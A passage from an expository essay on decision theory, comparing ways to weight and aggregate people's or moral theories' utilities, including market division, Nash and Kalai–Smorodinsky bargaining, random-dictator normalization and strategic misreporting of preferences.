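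Σ Bᵢ ln uᵢ(xᵢ)

among all ways of dividing the available goods. Their result was for utilities like those in the example, where a bundle's value is the sum of its parts. Eisenberg later extended it to other continuous functions, provided that doubling everything in a bundle doubles its value, and that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. The goods must be divisible, every party must want something, and each party must care only about its own bundle.

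To see why this works in the simpler case, let vᵢⱼ be the value to party i of one unit of good j. If we increase party i's amount of that good slightly, the sum rises at a rate of Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for everyone who receives some of the good, and no higher for anyone else. If we treat the rate as the good's price, pⱼ, then for every good that party i receives,

vᵢⱼ/pⱼ = uᵢ/Bᵢ.

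Each good that agent i receives therefore gives it the same value per token, and no other good gives it more. Multiplying the price of each of these goods, Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ, by the amount the agent receives and adding the results gives Bᵢ, so the agent spends exactly its budget.

The scale has no effect because ln(10u) = ln 10 + ln u, so changing it adds the same constant to the total for every division. The zero does matter here, and the doubling condition sets it at receiving nothing. With equal budgets, the formula maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, much like Nash's bargaining solution. But the market outcome depends only on how each party ranks bundles, so the functions in the formula needn't be vNM utility functions, and a party's attitude to gambles makes no difference.

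This division implies a relative scale for Ana's and Ben's utilities, although we didn't need one to find it. A friend who multiplied Ana's utilities by 2/3 and added Ben's could choose the same division, because no other division has a higher total. If there were four wheels of cheese instead of one, Ana would get all the wine and half a wheel, and the implied multiplier would be 1. Only the supply of cheese changed, so we can't interpret the multiplier as a measure of how much Ana cares compared with Ben.

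Equal budgets also don't make people equally well off. If Ana needed expensive medicine to enjoy anything else, she would get much less than Ben from the same number of tokens. We might want to give her more tokens, but her ranking of bundles doesn't determine how many more.

### Dividing resources among moral theories

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd applies a similar idea to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. He imagines J, who earns money to give it away. She has 60% confidence in a theory that strongly favours global health charities and 40% in one that strongly favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to fighting climate change.

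Maximizing expected choice-worthiness usually gives a different answer. Suppose each theory considers a dollar five times as valuable when it goes to that theory's favourite charity as when it goes to the other, and the two theories share a scale. If J gives h% to global health, the expected value is

0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

so she should give everything to global health. Lloyd's approach treats each theory as an agent that owns a share of J's resources proportional to her confidence in it. Each agent spends its share on its favourite charity, so J splits her donations 60–40. Their scales play no part in this.

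Not everyone will share Lloyd's intuition that J should split her donations. He acknowledges that people often divide their savings evenly among the funds available to them, so those offered four bond funds and one stock fund may put four fifths of their money into bonds. This looks like a bias, and J's split could be another example of it. Lloyd replies that his intuition about J survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investing. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like proportional splitting to distribute billions of dollars. This shows that the method is practical, but the philanthropists could all be making the same mistake.

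Theories can also trade their shares. In Lloyd's second example, Kathleen has to choose a career as well as where to donate. Each theory gets a share of her working hours and a share of her money. Suppose that, according to one theory, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and according to the other, it most needs donations to global health. The climate theory can then trade its money for some of the health theory's hours. Kathleen might spend part of her time on climate research and the rest writing software, and give all her money to global health. Both theories rank this above spending their original shares separately.

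If Kathleen can only do climate research full-time, the climate theory has to buy all of the health theory's hours. It may not be able to afford them, even with all its money and everything she would earn as a researcher. Both theories may then prefer that she write software full-time, and each will donate its share of her earnings.

When the buyer would pay more than the seller's lowest price, many prices would suit them both. Lloyd needs another rule to choose one. He avoids Nash's bargaining solution because it requires vNM utilities and can penalize a theory for being averse to risk. In one of Lloyd's examples, such a theory gets only half of J's money despite having 60% of her confidence.

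The Eisenberg–Gale result doesn't in general apply to these agents, because a moral theory ranks outcomes by what happens to all the resources, whoever controls them. It also doesn't apply to Ana and Ben's original problem, since they have to share one option. For choices like this, Lloyd gives each party a fair chance of winning a lottery, and the winner decides what happens. Ana and Ben would each have a 50% chance. Ben would choose Q if he won, and Ana could agree to choose P instead of R if she won, which would be no worse for her and better for Ben.

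They might do better by trading their chances for shares of the friend's budget. Suppose each starts with half of the budget and, for each of them, every further 1% is worth as much as the last. Moving one percentage point of probability from Q to P gains Ana 0.01, which is worth 0.5% of the budget to her. Ben loses 0.04, which is worth 0.4% of the budget to him. So Ana can buy Ben's whole 50% chance for between 20% and 25% of the budget, and they both gain. If 1% of the budget were worth only 0.05 to Ben, he would instead buy Ana's chance, for between 25% and 40%.

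P wins in the first case and Q in the second, just as when we gave a share of the budget the same value for everyone and added up utilities. But now the person who gives way gets compensation. The trade also doesn't require anyone to judge whose preference is stronger, because each person only compares a chance with a share of the budget.

### When resources matter too little or too much

If an agent has no use for resources, λ is zero and we can't divide by it. If it has almost no use for them, its other preferences get enormous weight. For example, if 1% of the budget were worth only 0.0001 to Ana, her preference for P over Q would count as 10,000. If extra resources made her worse off, λ would be negative, and dividing by it would reverse her preferences.

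The commenter who proposed fixing the value of $1 recognized that this could go wrong for theories that place little or no value on dollars, and suggested using a small share of everything one owns instead. The commenter also thought it less worrying to give such a theory a lot of weight, since following it probably wouldn't require any resources. But the theory could still dominate decisions that don't involve resources. If Sophie's absolute ban on lying assigned almost no value to money, fixing the value of $1 could make the ban override everything else whenever she considered telling a lie.

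A fixed share limits this influence. If Ana valued the budget only for trading, she would give up her whole half if necessary to make sure of P. Ben would trade his 50% chance for 20% of the budget, so she would have enough. But if 1% of the budget were worth only 0.02 to him, her half would be worth 1 to him, and he would give up only 25 percentage points for it. P would then have a 75% chance, however much Ana wanted it.

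An agent that needs only a small amount causes a similar problem. Suppose Ben wants a fifth of the budget and has no use for more. Once he has it, λ is zero, so his view about P and Q gets unlimited weight. In a market where the budget is the only good, he would buy his fifth and leave some of his tokens unspent, and Ana would get the rest of the budget. The condition about doubling no longer holds, but in this simple case the market still works without giving Ben extra power.

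If total utilitarianism says every dollar does as much good as the one before, λ is finite even though the theory's utilities have no limit, so we can use this rule where the zero–one rule fails. But the result may depend on when we set the scale. A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019) describes the problem for someone who doesn't know how large the universe is. If we set the scale before learning the universe's size, we will put almost all our efforts into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

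For example, suppose a dollar would produce a million units of well-being if the universe is large and one unit if it is small, and the two are equally likely. Its expected value is about 500,000 units, so we divide by that. A dollar is then worth about 2 to total utilitarianism if we learn that the universe is large, and about 0.000002 if we learn that it is small. If an equally probable rival theory always values a dollar at 1, the rival would get none of the resources in the large universe and all of them in the small one. If we set the scale again after learning the size, a dollar would be worth 1 to total utilitarianism in both cases, and the theory would have no more influence in the large universe than in the small one, even though a dollar does a million times as much good in the large one.

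Parties with equal shares might choose the extreme result themselves. Before they learn the size of the universe, the total utilitarian could offer to trade its half of the money in the small universe for nearly all of the rival's half in the large one. Because the rival considers the two universes equally likely and values money equally in both, it expects to gain slightly from this trade, and the total utilitarian expects to gain far more. They would reach almost the same division as when we set the scale first, but no one would have to compare their utilities.

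## Weights that come out of bargaining

When Ana bought Ben's chance of choosing, any price between 20% and 25% of the budget would have left them both better off. Bargaining theory is about which of several possible agreements two parties will or should reach. Some of its best-known solutions don't require comparing the parties' utilities, but each implies a weight for each party's utility function. These weights can be mistaken for strengths of preference.

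### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumes they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. They can agree to a lottery as well as to a definite option. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed outcome, the disagreement point. Nash gives this outcome utility 0 for both people, which fixes the zero of each person's utility function but not the unit.

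Kaczmarek and colleagues list four conditions that together single out Nash's solution:

- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utility function by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- Efficiency: no other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if we can choose units that make the two parties' positions interchangeable, they get equal utilities in those units.
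- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

The first condition excludes any comparison of strength. Even if Ana cared a thousand times as much as Ben, the agreement would be the same. Nash treats the condition as a consequence of using vNM utility functions, whose units are arbitrary. The symmetry condition doesn't compare the parties either, since it requires only that some choice of units make their positions interchangeable.

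The solution is the agreement x that maximizes the product of the parties' gains,

[u(x) − u(d)] × [v(x) − v(d)],

where d is the disagreement point and neither party does worse than at d. Multiplying u by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same agreement comes first.

To prove that no other solution meets the conditions, Nash chooses units in which the agreement with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have a total gain above 2. Suppose one gave gains of 1 + a and 1 + b, with a + b > 0. The parties could agree to a lottery with a small chance t of that agreement and the original one otherwise. The product would be

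(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab,

which is more than 1 when t is small enough. But we assumed that 1 was the highest product. On a graph of the two gains, every available agreement therefore fits inside a large square that has one side along the line where the gains total 2, and that looks the same if we swap the parties. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select a gain of 1 for each party. By the last condition, the parties still choose this when we remove whatever isn't really available.

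The proof also shows that, in these units, the solution has the highest total gain as well as the highest product. If the parties gain g₁ and g₂ in their original units, the solution therefore maximizes

u(x)/g₁ + v(x)/g₂.

Each party's weight is one divided by its gain from the agreement. We can call these derived weights, because nobody chooses them and we can't calculate them until we know the agreement.

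In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine items, such as a book, a ball and a pen. Under his solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the derived weights are 1/12 and 1/5, which is equivalent to multiplying Jack's numbers by 2.4. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Bill would keep it if each item went to whoever had the higher number. After Jack's numbers are multiplied by 2.4, the same rule gives him the ball and allocates every other item as Nash's solution does. Tripling all of Jack's numbers at the start would have raised his gain to 15 and lowered the multiplier to 0.8, but the trade would have been the same.

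### Ana and Ben strike a bargain

Suppose that Ana and Ben can agree to choose P with probability p and Q otherwise. They can ignore the dominated options, R and S. Ana's utility is then p, and Ben's is p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. If they don't agree, the friend gives them nothing, which each of them finds exactly as bad as their worst option. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so they maximize

p(5 − 4p).

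The derivative is 5 − 8p, so they choose P with probability 5/8.

Now suppose the friend will choose S unless Ana and Ben agree. Without an agreement, Ana gets the same as before, but Ben now gets 2. They maximize p(3 − 4p), and the probability of P falls to 3/8. Ben does better because he would lose less if they failed to agree.

| | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at S |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P | 5/8 | 3/8 |
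| Ana's gain | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Ben's gain | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ana's derived weight | 1.6 | 2.67 |
| Ben's derived weight | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Ana's weight divided by Ben's | 4 | 4 |

The ratio of the weights is 4 in both cases, although Ben is in a much stronger position in the second. When probability moves from Q to P, Ben always loses 4 units for each unit Ana gains. If Ana's weight were more than four times Ben's, P for certain would have the highest weighted total, and if it were less, Q for certain would. A lottery between them can have the highest total only if the ratio is exactly 4, and then every lottery over P and Q ties, so the weights don't determine whether the chance of P should be 5/8 or 3/8. The ratio is therefore just the slope of the line between P and Q on a graph of the two utilities, ignoring the minus sign.

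A new option can change the weights without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose someone proposes a compromise, V, worth 0.8 to Ana and 4.6 to Ben. With disagreement at (0, 0), Ana and Ben choose V because its product is 3.68, compared with about 1.56 for the best lottery over P and Q. The ratio of their derived weights is then 4.6/0.8 = 5.75. With disagreement at S, they still choose V, but the ratio is 3.25. They would choose V at any ratio between 0.5 and 18. If the ratio measured how much a unit of Ana's utility matters compared with a unit of Ben's, then proposing V would have changed how much they care.

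*Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, apart from ties, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. We could therefore calculate weights just as easily for an outcome that Ben imposed on Ana by force.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

The commenter who proposed fixing the value of $1 also looked for weights consistent with the outcome they produce. The first version set each party's weight to one divided by the amount by which the outcome fell short of that party's favourite. This had the same sign error as the dollar proposal, because a party gained weight as it got closer to what it wanted. For example, if P has a probability of 0.6, Ana falls short by 0.4 and Ben by 2.4. Ana's weight is then six times Ben's, which favours choosing P for certain.

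The commenter noted that we could instead base each party's weight on its gain over a default, as Nash does. A party's weight then falls as it gains more. If the default gives both parties 0, a 60% chance of P makes the ratio of their weights about 4.3, which favours more P, and a 70% chance makes it about 3.1, which favours less. Only at a chance of 5/8 is the ratio exactly 4, which favours neither more P nor less.

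We can also show that no two different outcomes fit their own weights. Suppose that outcomes u and u′ both did, with weights w and w′, and consider the sum

Σ (uᵢ − u′ᵢ)(wᵢ − w′ᵢ).

No term can be positive, because a party with higher utility has a lower weight. But the sum can't be negative, because u has the highest total under w and u′ has the highest total under w′. So every term is zero, which means the two outcomes give everyone the same utility. The commenter first gave this argument for the mistaken version, where it fails because weights rise with utility.

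### If there is a true scale

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch 2012) distinguishes two interpretations of the numbers in a bargaining problem. They may be vNM utilities, or they may measure something comparable between people, such as willingness to pay. Maximizing the total gain or giving everyone an equal gain makes sense only in the second case. Harsanyi showed in 1959 that Nash's solution does both if we choose units in which each party gains 1 from it. We have to find the solution before we can choose these units, so the result doesn't show that the solution is both efficient and fair.

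Rachmilevitch uses the two standards to characterize Nash's solution. Suppose there is a true scale, but we don't know it. With two parties, Nash's solution is the only continuous and scale-invariant one that always gives each party at least the smaller of two amounts: what they would get if we maximized the total gain, and what they would get if we equalized the gains.

To see why, suppose that disagreement is at (0, 0) and that Ana's function should be multiplied by k. If p is the chance of P, equal gains require kp = 5 − 4p, so p = 5/(k + 4). The total gain is highest at P if k is above 4 and at Q if k is below 4. If k is slightly above 4, the guarantee requires p to be between just under 5/8 and 1. If k is slightly below 4, it requires p to be between 0 and just over 5/8. A solution that doesn't depend on k has to satisfy both requirements however close k is to 4, so it must choose p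 = 5/8.

This is a reason to choose 5/8 if we know nothing about k, but it gives us no information about k. The argument also works only for two parties, since no scale-invariant solution can give the same guarantee to three or more.

One could defend scale invariance even if we knew k. Rachmilevitch suggests that when two people divide a pie, neither should get a larger share just because the other is less willing to pay for it. On this view, the strengths of their preferences are comparable, but letting those strengths affect the division would be unfair.

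Kalai (1977), however, in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gives other plausible conditions on the bargaining process under which the parties must be comparing their utilities. If Ana and Ben equalized their gains, for example, they would choose P for certain with the original numbers, but with a probability of only 5/14 if we multiplied Ana's numbers by 10. Pivato points out that some solutions of this kind follow from conditions we might well want, so refusing to compare utilities means giving up some of those conditions.

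### Equal fractions and total control

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, give four axioms that single out a different scale-invariant solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With disagreement at (0, 0), Ana could gain at most 1 and Ben at most 5. Setting p/1 equal to (5 − 4p)/5 gives a 5/9 chance of P.

With disagreement at S, Ben won't accept less than 2, so p, the chance of P, can't be more than 3/4. Ana can gain at most 0.75, and Ben at most 3. Setting p/0.75 equal to (3 − 4p)/3 gives p = 3/8, the same as Nash's solution. If we had counted P with certainty as Ana's best possible outcome, the answer would have been 3/7. The reason to exclude that outcome, given in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, is that voluntary bargaining can't leave anyone worse off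 than disagreement would.

This solution violates Nash's last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) explains that many economists have wanted to avoid that condition because it requires the same choice even if removing some options greatly changes the balance of power. Suppose the friend refuses to allow more than a 5/8 chance of P. Nash's solution still gives Ana 5/8, although this is now the most she could get. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, her chance falls from 5/9 to 5/12. We could say that Ana has lost bargaining power, or that she has lost only options she wasn't going to get anyway.

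The mutual worth solution divides each party's utilities by what it would gain from complete control, then maximizes the sum of the normalized gains. With the default at (0, 0), we divide Ana's function by 1 and Ben's by 5, and P wins 1.2 to 1. With the default at S, we divide Ben's by 3 instead, and Q wins about 1.67 to 1.33. As *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains, Kalai and Smorodinsky start from a similar normalization but maximize the smaller of the normalized gains.

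| | Default at (0, 0) | Default at S |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5/8 chance of P | 3/8 chance of P |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5/9 chance of P | 3/8 chance of P |
| Mutual worth | P | Q |

In the last case, Q is no better for Ana than S, so a real bargainer in her position would have no reason to accept the agreement.

### Scales that depend on the other parties

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls a normalization individual if each function's scale depends only on that function, and collective if it can also depend on the other functions or on how probable they are. The zero–one and variance rules are individual. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are collective, because what Ana gains depends partly on what Ben wants. The mutual worth solution is individual only if we choose each party's default without considering the others, which, according to the post, would go against the spirit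 of the rule.

Armstrong proposes another collective rule in *Best utility normalisation method to date*. We imagine letting a randomly chosen party decide everything, then divide each party's utility function by the difference between the utility of its favourite outcome and the utility it would expect from this random dictator. Unlike the max-mean rule, this rule gives the same result if we add copies of an option or options that no party would consider sensible.

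If Ana would choose P and Ben would choose Q, the random dictator gives Ana an expected utility of 0.5 and Ben 3. These fall short of their favourites by 0.5 and 2, so we multiply Ana's function by 4 relative to Ben's, and P and Q tie. But Ana likes R as much as P, and if she announces that she would choose R instead, Ben's expected utility drops to 2.5. His difference rises to 2.5, Ana's multiplier rises to 5, and P wins. A commenter on the post warns that a party might name an action slightly worse for itself to reduce the others' weights. Ana can reduce Ben's weight without naming an action that is any worse for her.

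Another problem, which Armstrong recognizes, is that the rule counts popular views twice. A random dictator is more likely to satisfy a view that many parties share, so each of those parties falls less far short of its favourite and gets a larger weight. We then count that larger weight once for each of them. The next table shows the weight on the function of each person with Ana's preferences, relative to the weight on Ben's, as more such people join. It assumes that they would all choose P as dictators, and that the disagreement point for Nash's solution is (0, 0).

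| People with Ana's preferences | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero–one rule | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nash's solution | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Random-dictator rule | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Under Nash's solution, the group has four times Ben's weight whatever its size. Each member's weight falls as the group grows, because a larger group gets a higher chance of P and so each member gains more. Under the random-dictator rule, three such people have a combined weight 36 times Ben's, or nine times what one of them would have alone. With these weights, P beats the compromise V, if it is available, by 37 to 33.4. If each of the three had kept a multiplier of 4, V would have won by 14.2 to 13.

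Armstrong isn't sure how much this matters, and says that the obvious fixes make the rule discontinuous. The rule can still select compromises that a random dictator never would. Suppose several parties each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, and they all value the same second choice at 1/2 and everything else at 0. With more than two parties, the rule selects the shared second choice.

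Neither Ana's preferences nor Ben's change from one column of the table to the next. A collective rule can still be a reasonable way to decide, but its multiplier depends on who else is involved, so the multiplier can't be a fact about Ana and Ben alone.

### Weights put in beforehand

We may want to give one party extra influence because it has more power, or because it is a moral theory that we find more probable. We can do this by raising each party's gain to a power before multiplying. If Ana's exponent is a and Ben's is 1 − a, they maximize

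[u(x) − u(d)]ᵃ × [v(x) − v(d)]¹⁻ᵃ.

With disagreement at (0, 0), the chance of P is 5a/4, up to a maximum of 1. If Ana's exponent a is 0.6, the chance of P rises from 5/8 to 3/4, so Ana gains 0.75 and Ben gains 2. Each derived weight is now the exponent divided by the gain, which gives 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for Ana and 0.4/2 = 0.2 for Ben, so the ratio is still 4.

We choose the exponents before the bargaining starts, like the budgets in a market with tokens, and we need a reason for our choice. An exponent of 0.6 might represent 60% confidence in a theory, and evidence and arguments can change that confidence. The derived weights come out of the bargaining and depend on which agreements are possible. Neither kind of weight measures how strongly Ana prefers P, because multiplying her utility function by any positive number leaves the exponents and the agreement unchanged.

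### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this version of Nash's solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and the person's confidence in each theory is its exponent. How we count theories doesn't matter, since being 60% confident in one theory has the same effect as being 30% confident in each of two identical copies (x⁰·³ × x⁰·³ = x⁰·⁶).

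The disagreement point is harder to find. When two people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact of this kind when the theories are in one person's mind. They suggest several candidates for the disagreement point. Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories, one with Ana's preferences and one with Ben's.

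| Disagreement point | Utilities | Chance of P |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst option | (0, 0) | 5/8 |
| Each theory's worst efficient option | (0, 1) | 1/2 |
| Random dictator, if Ana's theory would choose P | (0.5, 3) | 1/2 |
| Random dictator, if Ana's theory would choose R | (0.5, 2.5) | 9/16 |
| Doing nothing, if this leads to S | (0, 2) | 3/8 |

The first candidate can be changed by adding options that nobody would choose. If we add T, which is worth −1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the disagreement point moves to (−1, 0) and the chance of P falls from 5/8 to 1/8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a reason to prefer the second candidate, which uses only efficient options. But they note that someone who maximizes expected choice-worthiness could avoid the problem in the same way, by calculating the range or variance over efficient options alone.

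The disagreement point also affects how much an improbable theory can influence a decision. Suppose that Sophie can only lie to save her family or tell the truth, and that we set the disagreement point at the worse of these for each theory. Since she is 99% confident in utilitarianism, Nash's solution is a lottery in which she lies with probability 0.99. But suppose we use the worst of all possible options for each theory. Telling the truth might then be 10 billion units better than disagreement for utilitarianism, and lying would add only 4 more. If q is the chance that she tells the truth, she maximizes

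(10 billion + 4(1 − q))⁰·⁹⁹ × q⁰·⁰¹.

Reducing q lowers the second factor much more than it raises the first, so she must always tell the truth. Utilitarianism is in a weak bargaining position because it has so much to lose from disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that improbable theories can still dominate under Nash's solution, though somewhat less easily than under expected choice-worthiness.

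When there are resources to divide, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a more natural disagreement point, in which each theory spends its own share, as in Lloyd's approach. In one example, Jane is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If the theories don't agree, half of her money goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity. These cancel out, so both theories value the result at 0. Both value giving all the money to a malaria charity at 3, and this option has the highest product of the two theories' values. For choices that can't be divided, one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' proposals uses a lottery like Lloyd's, which leads back to the random dictator.

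Nash's solution also implies an attitude to risk. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, each multiplied by its exponent, so reducing a gain by some amount matters more than increasing it by the same amount. This is why someone using the solution may split a donation between two causes instead of giving everything to one. But the solution treats a suitably weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole sum as just as good as a split, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would agree.

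Using the solution also means violating the independence axiom. The friend would prefer a 5/8 chance of P, with Q otherwise, to either option for certain. An agent with a vNM utility function can't have this preference, because a lottery's expected utility can't be higher than the utility of its best prize. A friend who added up utilities with fixed weights would satisfy the axioms, but would need another way to choose the weights.

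A more practical objection is that the result depends on which decisions are considered together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to local homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours funding the work on extinction risk. A common-sense theory strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she follows each theory on the decision that is more important according to that theory, so she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. On scales from −10 to 10, this plan scores 9 under both theories and the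 two coin tosses score 0.

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness on a fixed scale avoids this problem if the two decisions are independent according to both theories. This is one of the main reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of that approach. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a 2024 version of the paper, in which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither approach was clearly better.

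Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she should follow the joint plan. This gives a sensible answer in her case, and it doesn't require anyone to plan a whole lifetime in advance, which nobody can do. But it means two people with the same opportunities and the same confidence in each theory may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

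## What each method adds to the preferences

Under Nash's solution, what a person should do can depend on how far ahead she can plan, which no moral theory specifies. The other methods also depend on something besides preferences. The next table gives each method's result for Ana and Ben, the extra input it uses, and a change to that input that alters the result.

| Method | Result | Extra input | A change that alters the result |
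|---|---|---|---|
| Zero–one rule | P | Option set | Someone adds T, which nobody would choose, and Q wins |
| Variance normalization | Q | Measure over options | Someone adds a copy of Q with its own equal weight, and P wins |
| Equal value of resources | P | Each person's holdings | Ben's holdings double, and Q wins |
| Nash's solution | 5/8 chance of P | Disagreement point | Disagreement leads to S instead of (0, 0), and the chance of P falls to 3/8 |

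None of these changes affects how Ana or Ben ranks lotteries over P, Q, R and S.

The methods also give different results when the preferences change. Under the zero–one rule, P beats Q as long as Ben likes P even slightly more than R, because Q's total is 1, all of it from Ben, while P gets 1 from Ana plus something from Ben. Under variance normalization, if Ben's other preferences stay the same, P wins only if he finds it at least as good as a gamble with about a 27% chance of Q and R otherwise. He actually finds it as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of Q, so P does not win.

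### Properties of the statistical rules

Armstrong checked five of the statistical rules for four properties that we might want any normalization to have.

| | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero–one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No | No |
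| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Reflection means that reversing all of an agent's preferences doesn't change the size of the gaps between its options. Max-mean lacks this property. Ben's best option is 3 units above his mean, but for someone with the opposite preferences, the best option is 2 units above the mean. The rule therefore divides Ben's function by 3 and the other person's by 2.

A method satisfies cloning if adding an exact copy of an option makes no difference. As we saw with the copy of Q, variance normalization satisfies cloning only if the copies share a single weight.

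The two irrelevance conditions are about facts that the friend will learn before choosing but that nobody cares about. Suppose it will rain tomorrow, with equal chances of morning and afternoon rain, and the friend can plan any of the four options for each case, which makes 16 plans. Weak irrelevance requires the scales to stay the same if we ignore the time of the rain. The mean absolute difference rule fails this test. Ana's multiplier is 4 if we ignore the time, so P and Q tie, but about 3.96 if we count all 16 plans, so Q wins. Variance normalization passes because counting all 16 plans halves both people's variances, which leaves Ana's multiplier at 3.74.

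Strong irrelevance requires the same thing when there is also another possibility, such as a dry day. Variance normalization fails this requirement, as it did when the friend had to choose a book for Ben if it rained.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls the zero–one rule the dumbest of the five but finds that it has surprisingly good properties. It also says that the search failed in a sense, since no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. The zero–one rule has all four properties, but T can still influence it because T is neither a copy of another option nor a distinction that nobody cares about. Excluding T's influence would require a stronger condition.

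### Why other options matter

The obvious candidate is Nash's last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing losing options not change the winner. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* claims that any efficient rule that satisfies this condition is a dictatorship, in which one party always gets its way.

Armstrong's *No independence of irrelevant alternatives* proves a version of this for rules that treat the parties symmetrically. Suppose two people have to choose between five options.

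| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Swapping the two people leaves the set of pairs unchanged, so an efficient and symmetric rule must choose option 3. If options 4 and 5 become unavailable, the rule should still choose option 3, by independence. But we can divide the first person's numbers by 2 and subtract 2 from the second person's without changing anyone's preferences. The first three options are then worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to the first person, and 1, 0.6 and 0 to the second. Swapping the people leaves this set of pairs unchanged too, so the rule must now choose option 2.

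The proof assumes that nothing outside the preferences fixes a zero or a unit. It doesn't apply to Nash's solution, because the disagreement point fixes the zeros. If disagreement gives both people 0, subtracting 2 from the second person's numbers changes that person's disagreement value to −2, and the three remaining options no longer form a symmetric problem. The claim in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is therefore too broad, since Nash's solution is efficient, is not a dictatorship, and satisfies independence as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

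One reader objected that options 4 and 5 are bargaining chips, so removing them weakens the first person's position. Armstrong accepted this and said any symmetric bargaining solution will have bargaining chips. The change from option 3 to option 2 is therefore reasonable as a prediction about bargaining. But losing options 4 and 5 doesn't make the first person care any less about getting option 3 instead of option 2, so the change can't reflect how strong the preferences are.

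Arrow's condition of the same name is about how a group ranks options, rather than which one it chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold if both the individuals and the group had vNM utility functions. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this with an added continuity condition and showed that it fails without one. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms to avoid the impossibility, and so arrive at the zero–one rule.

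### Misreporting preferences

So far, we have assumed that the friend knows what Ana and Ben prefer. If the friend has to ask them, the choice of normalization gives them reasons to lie.

Under variance normalization, Q wins if both are honest. But if Ana falsely claims that R is no better for her than Q or S, her reported utilities become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, so each unit of her utility counts for more. P, one of her two favourite options, then beats Q by 2.84 to 2.67.

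Ben can lie too. Ana can increase the gap between P and Q most by claiming that P is her favourite, Q is her least favourite, and R and S are exactly halfway between them. If Ben makes the opposite claim, all four options tie. The friend might then choose R or S, although replacing R with P, or S with Q, would be better for Ben and just as good for Ana.

Lying doesn't always lead to such a bad result. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, considers people who divide several goods under the zero–one rule and can misreport their utility functions. He shows that for any division they could reach by trading in a market with equal budgets, some set of reports produces that division and leaves nobody able to gain by changing only their own report. Under further conditions, these divisions are the only stable outcomes in which people don't randomize their reports.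 The result then depends little on the zero–one scales, because the market division depends only on how people rank bundles of goods.

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* shows that every efficient and symmetric rule rewards lying in some case. In his proof, two situations lead to the same reports. Each pair in the next table gives Xavier's utility, then Yara's.

| | First situation | Second situation | Reports in both |
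|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier's favourite | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Yara's favourite | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First compromise | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| Second compromise | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
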